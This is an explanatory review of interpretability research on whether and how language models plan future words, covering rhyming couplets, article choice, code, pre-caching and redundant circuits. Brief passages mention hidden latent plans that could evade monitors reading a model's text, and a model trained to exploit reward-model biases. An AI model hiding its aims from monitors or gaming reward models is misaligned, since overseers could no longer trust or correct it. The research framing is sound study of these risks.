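# How complete are mechanistic accounts of planning inside large models?

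## What would a complete account of planning inside a model contain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, step by step. Some of this research concerns planning in large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and some models settle on a later word before they reach it, although nothing in the procedure requires this. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models of the Qwen-3 family the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model they analysed this way, with 14 billion parameters, already held a representation of *accountant* at that point, and this representation caused it to continue with "an" instead of "a". Planning that happens in a model's internal activations and is not written out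 in its text is called latent planning.

A complete account of latent planning would identify every internal representation the model uses to plan, and describe where in the network each one forms, which later steps use it, and for which inputs this happens. It would also give some reason to believe that none had been missed. Most of the difficulty is in this last requirement, because of how these networks compute.

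### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Each new token takes one forward pass, in which a stack of layers turns the numbers representing the text so far into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer every token position carries a long vector of numbers through the whole stack, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

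h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP part (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts only add to the vector, so the final vector equals the original input plus everything the layers added, and a researcher can ask what each piece contributed.

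Attention is the important part for planning because it lets later forward passes read the internal state stored at earlier positions. A network may compute something at one position that isn't needed to predict the next token, and later passes can still use it. So a latent plan can outlast the forward pass that produced it without appearing as text.

### Features, superposition and dictionaries

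Most neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction almost at right angles to the others. The paper calls this superposition and produces it in very small networks. One network had to compress five quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. It kept only the two most important quantities when they were often active together, but stored more of them, with some interference between them, when each was rarely active.

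It is still unclear whether superposition causes polysemantic neurons in large models. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

Either way, researchers have mostly stopped reading single neurons and look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations, found by a tool, that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. The usual tool is a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few features:

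h ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the feature directions, and z gives the strength of each feature, with nearly all entries at zero. Training typically minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many features being active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A sparse autoencoder, the most common kind, reconstructs its own input. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer's computation.

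These dictionaries are large. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features for each layer of Qwen-3, while Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features across all the layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes, so the names are rough human interpretations. The formula has an "≈" because the dictionary reproduces the model's computation only approximately, and the part of the computation it misses has no named features.

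### Four tests, and what each can show

Suppose a researcher suspects that some internal state represents a future word. Four tests are standard.

Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but later steps in the network may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to dropping letter-shaped blocks into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word. A flexible probe can also score well by memorising its training labels.

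The other three tests change something inside the network and measure what happens to the output. Ablation removes a feature or component, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Steering pushes the activations along a chosen direction, or turns a feature up or down. Activation patching replaces part of the internal state with the corresponding state from another run, to see whether the output follows. Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components S on an input x as

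s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f is the model and M is some score of its output, such as how strongly it favours the right answer over a wrong one.

Lindsey and colleagues give a good example of what interventions add. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Does the computation go through Texas, or did the model memorise the sentence? When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed a group of features that promote naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. Then they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the answer became "Sacramento". A probe might well have found Texas in the activations. Only the swap shows that the answer depends on it. (Lindsey and colleagues think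 that a memorised shortcut operates alongside the two-step route, so even this small case has more than one mechanism.)

Research on planning also distinguishes between information that is present in a model and information the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read a coming rhyme from the line break in the larger models of three families, but patching at that point redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. They call a representation that a probe can find a "planning-compatible representation" and a site where patching changes the outcome a "causally active planning site."

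Interventions can also mislead. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a powerful intervention may damage the representation generally, making it hard to tell whether the behaviour changed because of that damage or because the target information was gone. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen also ran their interventions on randomly chosen features. Deleting random features occasionally hurt performance, but amplifying them never produced the improvement that amplifying the planning features did. Their amplification result is therefore more convincing than their deletion result.

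### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen propose a causal definition of latent planning. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if its representation of some token or concept t meets two conditions.

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k > 1. There is therefore at least one other token in between.
2. Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, that is, one into which t fits.

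In the accountant case, the features for *accountant* are active at "is", before the model has written the article. They activate other features that promote "an", the article that the planned word needs. Deleting the planning features on prompts that the models got right lowered the probability of the correct article. Multiplying them by five on prompts that the models got wrong raised it. Both effects appeared almost only when the correct article was "an". "A" is much more common, and the models tend to produce it without the planning features.

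There are at least two ways to explain this without planning. First, the *accountant* feature may happen to point partly towards "an" in the output, with no intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all others fixed. The effects were much weaker, so a good part of the influence passes through other features. Second, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same pattern appears with "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is less plausible. This reply carries less weight than the test because it relies only on plausibility.

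Their example of a case that fails is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may have an *Austin* representation as early as the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop "Austin" from appearing later. If so, condition 1 holds. But the word in between, "is", can be predicted without knowing the capital, so condition 2 fails unless the *Austin* representation helps to cause "is".

The definition separates planning from several things that resemble it. One is predictable output. A probe could easily read off the future outputs of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model needs no plan to print them. Another is a stored goal, like *Austin* above, where the model represents the target but doesn't work back from it to the steps that lead there. Hanna and Ameisen think most earlier research looked for such goals and called them plans.

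Neither condition requires a search over alternatives, in which a system works out the consequences of several options and picks one. A model could satisfy both conditions with a single target word and no comparison. Lindsey and colleagues found features for more than one candidate rhyme active before a line begins, but this is not yet evidence that the model compared their consequences.

Latent planning is also distinct from planning in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Anyone can read a written plan, although it may not match what the network is computing. A latent plan does not appear in the text. Hanna and Ameisen say latent planning matters for safety because a model could pursue a hidden aim without alerting a monitor that reads its text. A model can have both kinds of plan at once, so finding a written plan does not show whether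 there is another in the activations.

Researchers define planning differently, so what counts as all the planning in a model depends on the definition. *ParaScopes* (2025) works with a "planning decodability hypothesis", under which planning can be tested by what a decoder recovers, whatever the mechanism. By that standard even small models plan a little, since a decoder can recover the equivalent of five or more future tokens from their activations. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, closer to Hanna and Ameisen's. It requires a feature that both promotes a specific future token and influences the tokens before it. The test for the first requirement is whether the planned token is among the vocabulary items that the feature most directly promotes, so a plan held as a topic or an intention might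 not pass. Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions are the better standard for a completeness claim, because they require evidence that the model uses the plan and still allow the plan to be about a concept.

### Three scopes of completeness

"Complete" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The narrowest scope is all the computation on one prompt. Barez and colleagues call the search for the mechanism behind a single input "query-level circuit discovery", a circuit being the subset of components and connections that does the work. For methods that reconstruct activations, one measure of what is missing is the reconstruction error,

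E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over the inputs tested. Zero would mean that the features reproduce everything. Even then, most current methods trace the computation behind one output token, and a plan that plays out over ten tokens calls for several such traces joined together.

The second scope is all the mechanisms behind one behaviour, which researchers usually represent by a set of prompts that call for it. Hanna and Ameisen's *a/an* test, for example, uses 458 descriptions of professions and objects. A complete account would identify components that are necessary (without them the behaviour fails) and sufficient (on their own they reproduce it). Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. The rest might be noise, small corrections, or a second mechanism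 that takes over on a minority of prompts. Researchers could not distinguish these possibilities from an average over the whole set.

At its broadest, a complete account would cover every input the model could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to test one at a time. Elhage and colleagues argue that useful statements about safety need mechanistic accounts that hold over the full range of inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. They doubt that findings from narrow slices of the data will combine into such an account.

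### Why absence is harder than existence

To show that a model plans, a researcher needs to find one representation that satisfies both conditions on one input. To show that it does no planning beyond a list of known cases, the researcher must show that no representation outside the list satisfies both conditions on any input. That includes representations no tool has isolated and inputs nobody has tried.

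Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that similar mechanisms operate beyond the examples they examined. To show that no part of a network does a certain thing, researchers would want a way to check all of its basic units, which Elhage and colleagues call a universal quantifier over those units. If every neuron stood for one concept, researchers could check the neurons one by one. Where superposition occurs, neurons don't correspond to single concepts, so this method doesn't work. Researchers hope that a modular design, in which a separate component does the planning, would leave less of the model to search.

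Even a full list of features would not be enough. Elhage and colleagues make this point about deception. A model that represents the world will have features for deceptive behaviour, so the claim worth proving is that those features take no part in certain circuits. Similarly, any capable model will have a feature for *accountant*, and Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features seem simply to represent the word, in planning contexts and elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to check, for each feature in each kind of context, whether it causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it.

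Barez and colleagues say mechanistic methods are most needed for jobs such as verifying that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also warn that a mechanistic analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Even in one of the best-known successes, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the other half or their dictionary lacked features for the words it planned.

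## What lookahead has been found inside language models?

The best-known case is a single rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from late 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected to find that the model improvised, writing word by word, with features for the right sound and features for the subject matter combining to favour "rabbit" only at the last position.

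The researchers traced the influences on "rabbit" backwards with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others. They found that important parts of the mechanism were on the newline between the two lines. The end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line.

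When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping "like" as well as "rabbit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated other features that lead into comparisons and promoted "like". So the same representation caused the ending and shaped the words before it, which satisfies both conditions for latent planning.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from a different poem. They did this at one token position at a time, and the ending changed only when they did it at the newline.

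The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", the "green" injection produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". This is good evidence that the model can write towards a word it is given, but weaker evidence about what it does unaided, because the researchers supplied the target word.

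Without an injected plan, the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems. The model may plan nearly every poem, with the tool missing about half of the plans because its dictionary lacks features for the planned words. Or the model may plan only some poems, in which case the tool may be working well and some other mechanism produces the remaining rhymes. The 70% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model could follow an injected plan in a poem where it would not have made one itself.

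One could test the poems without planned-word features by swapping the model's entire internal state at the newline, which requires no feature dictionary. If the rhyme changed to match the new state, something at the newline would be controlling it. Researchers have run this kind of test on open-weight models.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui compared models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In their first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets and each model completed the second lines itself. They then trained linear probes to predict the model's rhyming word from its activations at a given position. In the largest models, probes at the newline predicted the word much better than probes at positions inside the second line.

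The couplet probes could predict the rhyming word, which comes eight tokens after the newline on average. On ordinary text, probe accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was about as good as guessing from word frequencies, so the couplet result reflects more than a general ability to see ahead. The signal also grows with model size. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap between the newline and the first word after it rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one.

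Ma and Rui then ran patching experiments on pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the internal state at one position and layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at layer 33 (of 62) redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples. In Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero at every layer. Patching all the layers at the newline at once gave similar results, redirecting the rhyme in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in the other 13 models.

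Most of these models encode the rhyme at the newline but make little or no use of it there. Patching the last word of the first line redirects their rhymes, so later positions can get the sound directly from that word. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the newline starts to work, a shift Ma and Rui call a handoff.

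Information about the rhyme reaches the newline through several attention heads acting together. Each layer has multiple heads, each with its own weights for choosing which positions to read. Patching any one head at the newline had no measurable effect, so testing heads only one at a time would have missed the mechanism. Ma and Rui therefore ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word, and patched several together. Patching the top three did almost nothing, but patching the top five redirected 46% of rhymes, about three-quarters of what replacing the whole state achieved. A stricter test, which passed on only the information that came from the last word, redirected 57% with the same five heads. Adding more heads didn't improve on this, and sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

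The patching results rest on five prompt pairs with 20 samples each, and at layer 33 the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The 63% is therefore a rough estimate, though the contrast between models is far larger than this uncertainty. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the newline or does so only when someone inserts a new state there. The handoff favours normal use, because once patching the last word stops working, the rhyme has to come from somewhere else. However, they measure only how the line ends, so their results don't test for backward planning.

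### Does the planned rhyme shape the line?

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 for backward planning and found little of it in couplets. They collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme.

The traced circuits look more like a late lookup of the rhyme than a plan. The model shows little sign of planning when it starts the second line. As the line nears its end, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings the rhyme sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model produces a rhyming word.

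A circuit diagram alone might miss a plan, so the researchers also changed the models' features directly. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original rhyme sound by −3 and added strongly amplified features for a different sound, taken from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning, since the best model rhymes only 60% of the time without intervention.

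The test for backward planning compared the line the model wrote under steering with the line it had originally written. The model was given each line without its last word and asked for a new one, while still being steered towards the new rhyme. If it had written the steered line to suit that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily when completing that line, but it did equally well with both.

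Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and they describe implicit planning, their term for latent planning, as a universal mechanism that is present even in the smallest. Their method needs no dictionary. For two rhyme families, such as words rhyming with "sick" and words rhyming with "pain", they averaged the model's activations over 85 opening lines each and took the difference:

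steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They then added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and let the model continue writing. In most models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymes without steering.

Their evidence for backward planning comes from a regeneration test. They deleted the last word of a second line the model had written, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every". They also deleted the whole first line, then had the model fill in the ending. With the first line gone, only the remaining words of the second line can favour a particular rhyme. All 23 models produced the original rhyme family more often than chance. The same test on steered lines produced the steered rhyme at similar rates.

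These results are easier to reconcile than the papers' conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues compare the effect of the line's words alone against chance, so even a slight bias towards the rhyme counts as success. Hanna and Ameisen compare two lines while the steering is still on, and its strong push towards the new rhyme could easily hide a slight advantage from the wording. The rule they used to select rhyme features also finds only a moderate share of them.

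There is a hint of the same effect in the Qwen-3 data. With steering switched off, the model used the original rhyme in nearly 100% of the original lines but only about 60% of the steered ones, so the steered wording may suit that rhyme less well. Hanna and Ameisen are cautious about this comparison because they had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, which inflates the figure for the original lines.

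Most plausibly, the second line usually carries some information about its rhyme, and this influence is weak in Qwen-3. It is less clear whether this should be called backward planning. For example, "night" and "bright" both rhyme with "light", and they share a subject. A line that drifts towards that subject will end in "-ight" more often, even if the model never worked back from an ending. The regeneration test can't distinguish this from planning.

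One of the positions where Maar and colleagues steered, the last word of the first line, is also a problem. All the models respond to steering there, typically in the lower layers, but changing the state at that word is a lot like changing the word itself. A model that only attended back to "sick" when producing the rhyme would respond in the same way. Steering at the newline avoids much of this problem, but the effect there was pronounced only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who found the newline effect in Gemma-3-27B by a different method and did not test Gemma-2.

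In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues looked for the components that carry the plan into the second line. They examined four couplets at points where steering changed the next word, and copied over the steered activations of only two attention heads. This recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect. Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually near the end. So here the rhyme affects words before the last one, though mostly late in the line.

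### A collection of separate abilities

Outside poetry, the evidence for planning a word or two ahead is stronger. On Hanna and Ameisen's *a/an* task, only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model reliably produced "an" when the upcoming noun required it. The smallest models always produced "a". With "is" and "are", some models computed the right number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their difficulty was in using the number early enough to choose the verb.

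The mid-sized models have planning features, but far fewer of these features are active when the models get an "an" example wrong than when they get one right. Hanna and Ameisen call these models' mechanisms nascent.

In a related test, Maar and colleagues wrote questions for pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered each model from one noun towards the other. The balance between "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. This result covers smaller models than the Qwen-3 result does, but it measures a shift in how often each article appears, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured how often a model chose the correct article without help.

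Hanna and Ameisen think these abilities do not share a mechanism. In their view, a model learns to plan separately for each kind of task, depending on how common the task is, how much it matters for reducing training loss, and how much capacity the model has. Models learn *a/an* agreement early because it comes up constantly and requires looking only one word past the article. The circuits follow a common pattern, in which features for the planned word activate other features that help produce the text leading up to it, but the components differ.

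Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-9B, where the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions and a different head seems important. The result is more convincing because two groups reached it with different models and methods.

Some of the larger Qwen-3 models may also be starting to plan for specific upcoming words. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a word such as "night" active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified these features on 100 short passages of children's stories, the model often produced the word, and the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit it, such as "had a recurring dream". Few outputs combined the word with coherent text and a suitable lead-in, and the results depended on how strongly the features were amplified.

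They offer a possible reason why planning is slow to develop. In pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct previous words, whatever it would have written itself. A model that fails to plan for "an" still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a model would have to continue from the words it had chosen, which might encourage planning. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

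### Planning in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* covers Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on programming problems and the carrot couplet. Gemma finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers found no feature that both promoted "habit" and influenced the words before it. Some features responded to the sound of the rhyme and others to compulsion ("had to grab"), and the features promoting "habit" mattered only at the final word. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected in Claude.

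Checking every feature at every position would have taken roughly 42 million tests for each prompt (26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens). The researchers shortened the search in steps:

1. For each token the model was about to write, they found a set of features that could recover at least 60% of the model's prediction on their own.
2. Within this set, they kept the features that promote some later token in the output.
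3. They subtracted these features and let the model continue. They counted a feature as planning if the next token changed, at least one token in between changed, and the later token disappeared.

The search would miss a plan represented outside this set of features, so the couplet result shows only that one particular method did not find planning.

The method did find cases of lookahead in code. One problem is to sort a list of tuples by their second element, which takes a function containing "x[1]". Features promoting "1" were already active when the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list. When those features were suppressed, the model closed the bracket, never wrote the "1", and failed the test. Another problem is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. Suppressing features for "sort" made the model abandon sorting and start a different program,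 which also failed.

The researchers analysed 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve. They labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 received neither label, so the counts are weak evidence of how common planning is in code. The researchers spent much of their effort on ambiguous cases. Sometimes the supposedly planned token already appeared in the prompt, and sometimes the intervention turned the output into nonsense, which could mean that it had removed a plan or merely damaged the model.

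Some of the positive cases are also open to doubt. In two of the three worked examples, including the tuple problem, the earliest planning feature is in the model's first layer. The model has done very little computation by then, so it seems unlikely to have settled on a solution. The feature might instead represent something in the problem statement that the model needs later, in which case removing it would still change everything that follows.

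The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The tuned version solved them all, but this is not informative because the researchers selected problems it could solve. In one of the base model's failures, some features promoted the correct next step in a formula while others promoted a wrong one. Suppressing the features for the wrong step produced the right formula. The researchers conclude that tuning improves the choice between plans and does not create the ability to plan. This example fits that conclusion, but 13 problems is a small sample.

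How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's computation before its first output token into a short code, then measured how much information the code carries about each later token. For text generated from a formal grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens. For path-finding problems, it stayed comparatively informative about tokens further along. This makes sense, since something many steps later can make the first step on a path wrong. But the measure is a correlation, like a probe's accuracy, and does not show that the later tokens depend on the information in the code.

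### Preparation that isn't planning

A model's activations can help it predict later tokens even if training never encouraged the model to prepare for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two possibilities in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even though it is irrelevant to the next token. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and that information also happens to be useful at later positions.

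Ordinary training permits both. Write θᵢ for the weights the model uses at position i and ℓⱼ for its loss, or prediction error, at position j. (In practice the weights are the same at every position, but treating them separately shows where each training signal comes from.) The gradient that training follows is then

Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to help a later prediction, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without these later terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models were.

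They first built an artificial task in which preparation pays. The model reads a series of random numbers xₙ and must output

yₙ = zₙ · Σᵢ₌₁¹⁰ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

where zₙ is 1 with some probability p and otherwise 0. When zₙ is 0, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is 1, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once. It is much easier to compute one sine at each position and store it, although that sine is useless at the time. With p = 0.3, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, where a model that always answers zero scores 1.26. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model was storing the sines.

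Real text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, both ways. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic version 3.40, and a version that could not read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text without any training to prepare for later text. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested, so the GPT-2 result may understate its importance in current models.

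More recent work on Gemma-2 also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then checked which features the map relied on. The map relied less on features that looked pre-cached than on features that directly serve the next prediction. The paper presents this as strong evidence that lookahead comes from overlap between what different positions need, and not from implicit planning. That conclusion seems too strong, because a linear map shows which features make future tokens easy to predict, and the model may not use those features to produce them.

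The breadcrumbs result also has limited bearing on latent planning. The stored sines are a clear case of pre-caching, but the model uses them to compute a later answer, and they don't represent a future output. The *accountant* feature does represent a future output, and it immediately helps the model choose "an". Because the feature lowers the loss on the next token, myopic training could in principle produce it. The same is true of any plan that shapes the next word, so a small gap between ordinary and myopic training is compatible with a good deal of latent planning.

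The table lists the main studies by what they tested and where. Related work has found lookahead in networks that play games such as chess.

| Study | Model | Task | Site | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplets | Newline | Suppressing and injecting features |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14B | *A/an*, *is/are* | Token before the article or verb | Deleting and amplifying features |
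| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14B | Couplets | End of first line | Swapping rhyme features, then replacing the last word |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen-3, Gemma-3, Llama-3, up to 70B | Couplets | Last word; newline in Gemma-3-27B | Probing and activation patching |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32B | Couplets, questions | Last word or newline; end of question | Steering; regenerating the last word of couplets |
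| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Code, one couplet | Varies by problem | Suppressing features that promote a later token |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia up to 2.8B | General text | All positions | Training without the signal from later tokens |

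## Does finding one lookahead mechanism rule out others?

The experiments on rhymes and articles invite a simple argument:

1. Researchers found a mechanism inside the model that represents a later word.
2. When they altered this mechanism, the output changed.
3. Therefore this mechanism is how the model plans.

Finding one lookahead mechanism does not rule out others. If altering a mechanism changes the output, the mechanism is one cause of that output. Showing that it is the only planning mechanism would also require evidence about the rest of the model.

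Lindsey and colleagues describe a case, unrelated to planning, where the same argument would go wrong. They studied a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases promoted this answer, but only weakly. Features for ordinary recipe contexts, such as herbs, promoted it more strongly and did not depend on the bias features. Even so, steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A researcher who knew only about the bias features could have shown that they promoted the answer and that steering against them changed it, and still missed the stronger pathway.

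### Mechanisms that run in parallel

In the Dallas example, direct positive connections from the "Dallas" features to "Austin" form a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The California swap does not show that this shortcut was inactive, because the injected features may have outweighed it.

The pathways also do different jobs. When the model computes 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used the same last-digit features to predict the year in an academic citation. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, so something else was supplying the first three.

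Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception", because they found several pathways for almost every prompt they investigated. Their evidence comes mostly from attribution graphs of a single model, and these graphs can include connections that the original model lacks. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews similar evidence from earlier work on Llama-2 7B, in which several interchangeable pathways wrote the answer at the same time during chain-of-thought reasoning.

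A rhyme could have several sources too. A model might choose a word at the newline and also look up the rhyme sound near the end of the line, as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. An account of the plan at the newline would then be correct but would describe only part of how the model rhymes. The other part might be a second plan, or it might not be planning at all.

### How redundancy hides a mechanism

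Parallel pathways are hardest to detect when each is enough by itself. Suppose a model has two pathways, A and B, and either can produce a rhyme. The model gives the rhyming word a probability of 0.9 if at least one pathway works and 0.1 if neither does. Removing either pathway alone leaves the probability at 0.9, because the other still works, while removing both lowers it to 0.1. A researcher who tests the pathways only one at a time will record no effect for either and may conclude that neither contributes.

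Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort such combinations into three kinds, which they name after logic gates. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an AND gate, every input is necessary. In an additive gate, each input contributes a share. With the same starting and final probabilities, the three kinds look like this:

| Combination of A and B | Both present | One present | Neither present |
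|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| AND | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Additive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Most methods for finding circuits use "noising", which starts from a normal run of the model and replaces the activations of one part at a time with those from an altered input. In the table, this moves from "both present" to "one present", which lowers the probability for AND and additive gates but not for OR gates. "Denoising" starts from the altered run and restores one part at a time from the normal run. This moves from "neither present" to "one present", which reveals OR and additive gates but not AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore run both and compare the results.

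They checked the classification on GPT-2 small. Removing one connection from a supposed OR gate had little effect. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two, while for additive gates the damage grew with each removal. They also found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. The procedure needs the noising and denoising circuits to be about the same size. If one is much larger, it mislabels additive connections.

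Standard methods also tend to omit backup paths because they search for a small circuit that reproduces the model's output. Where either of two paths is enough to produce that output (an OR gate), dropping one makes the circuit smaller without reducing its accuracy. Finding a single mechanism with these methods is therefore weak evidence that the model contains only one.

Combining noising and denoising can still miss a mechanism if researchers test one part at a time. Suppose pathways A and B can each produce the behavior, but B works only when two parts, b₁ and b₂, are both present. Removing b₁ from the normal run has no effect because A still works. Restoring b₁ to the altered run has no effect because b₂ is still missing. Researchers would have to intervene on several parts together to find b₁. In planning research on Gemma-3-27B, patching individual attention heads had no measurable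 effect on the rhyme, but patching five together did, so testing heads one at a time would have missed their combined effect.

### When other parts compensate

Some of this redundancy becomes visible only when researchers remove a component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) analysed how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", and the paper measures performance by how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", using the scores (logits) that the model converts to probabilities. A group of attention heads, the "name movers", copies the right name to the output.

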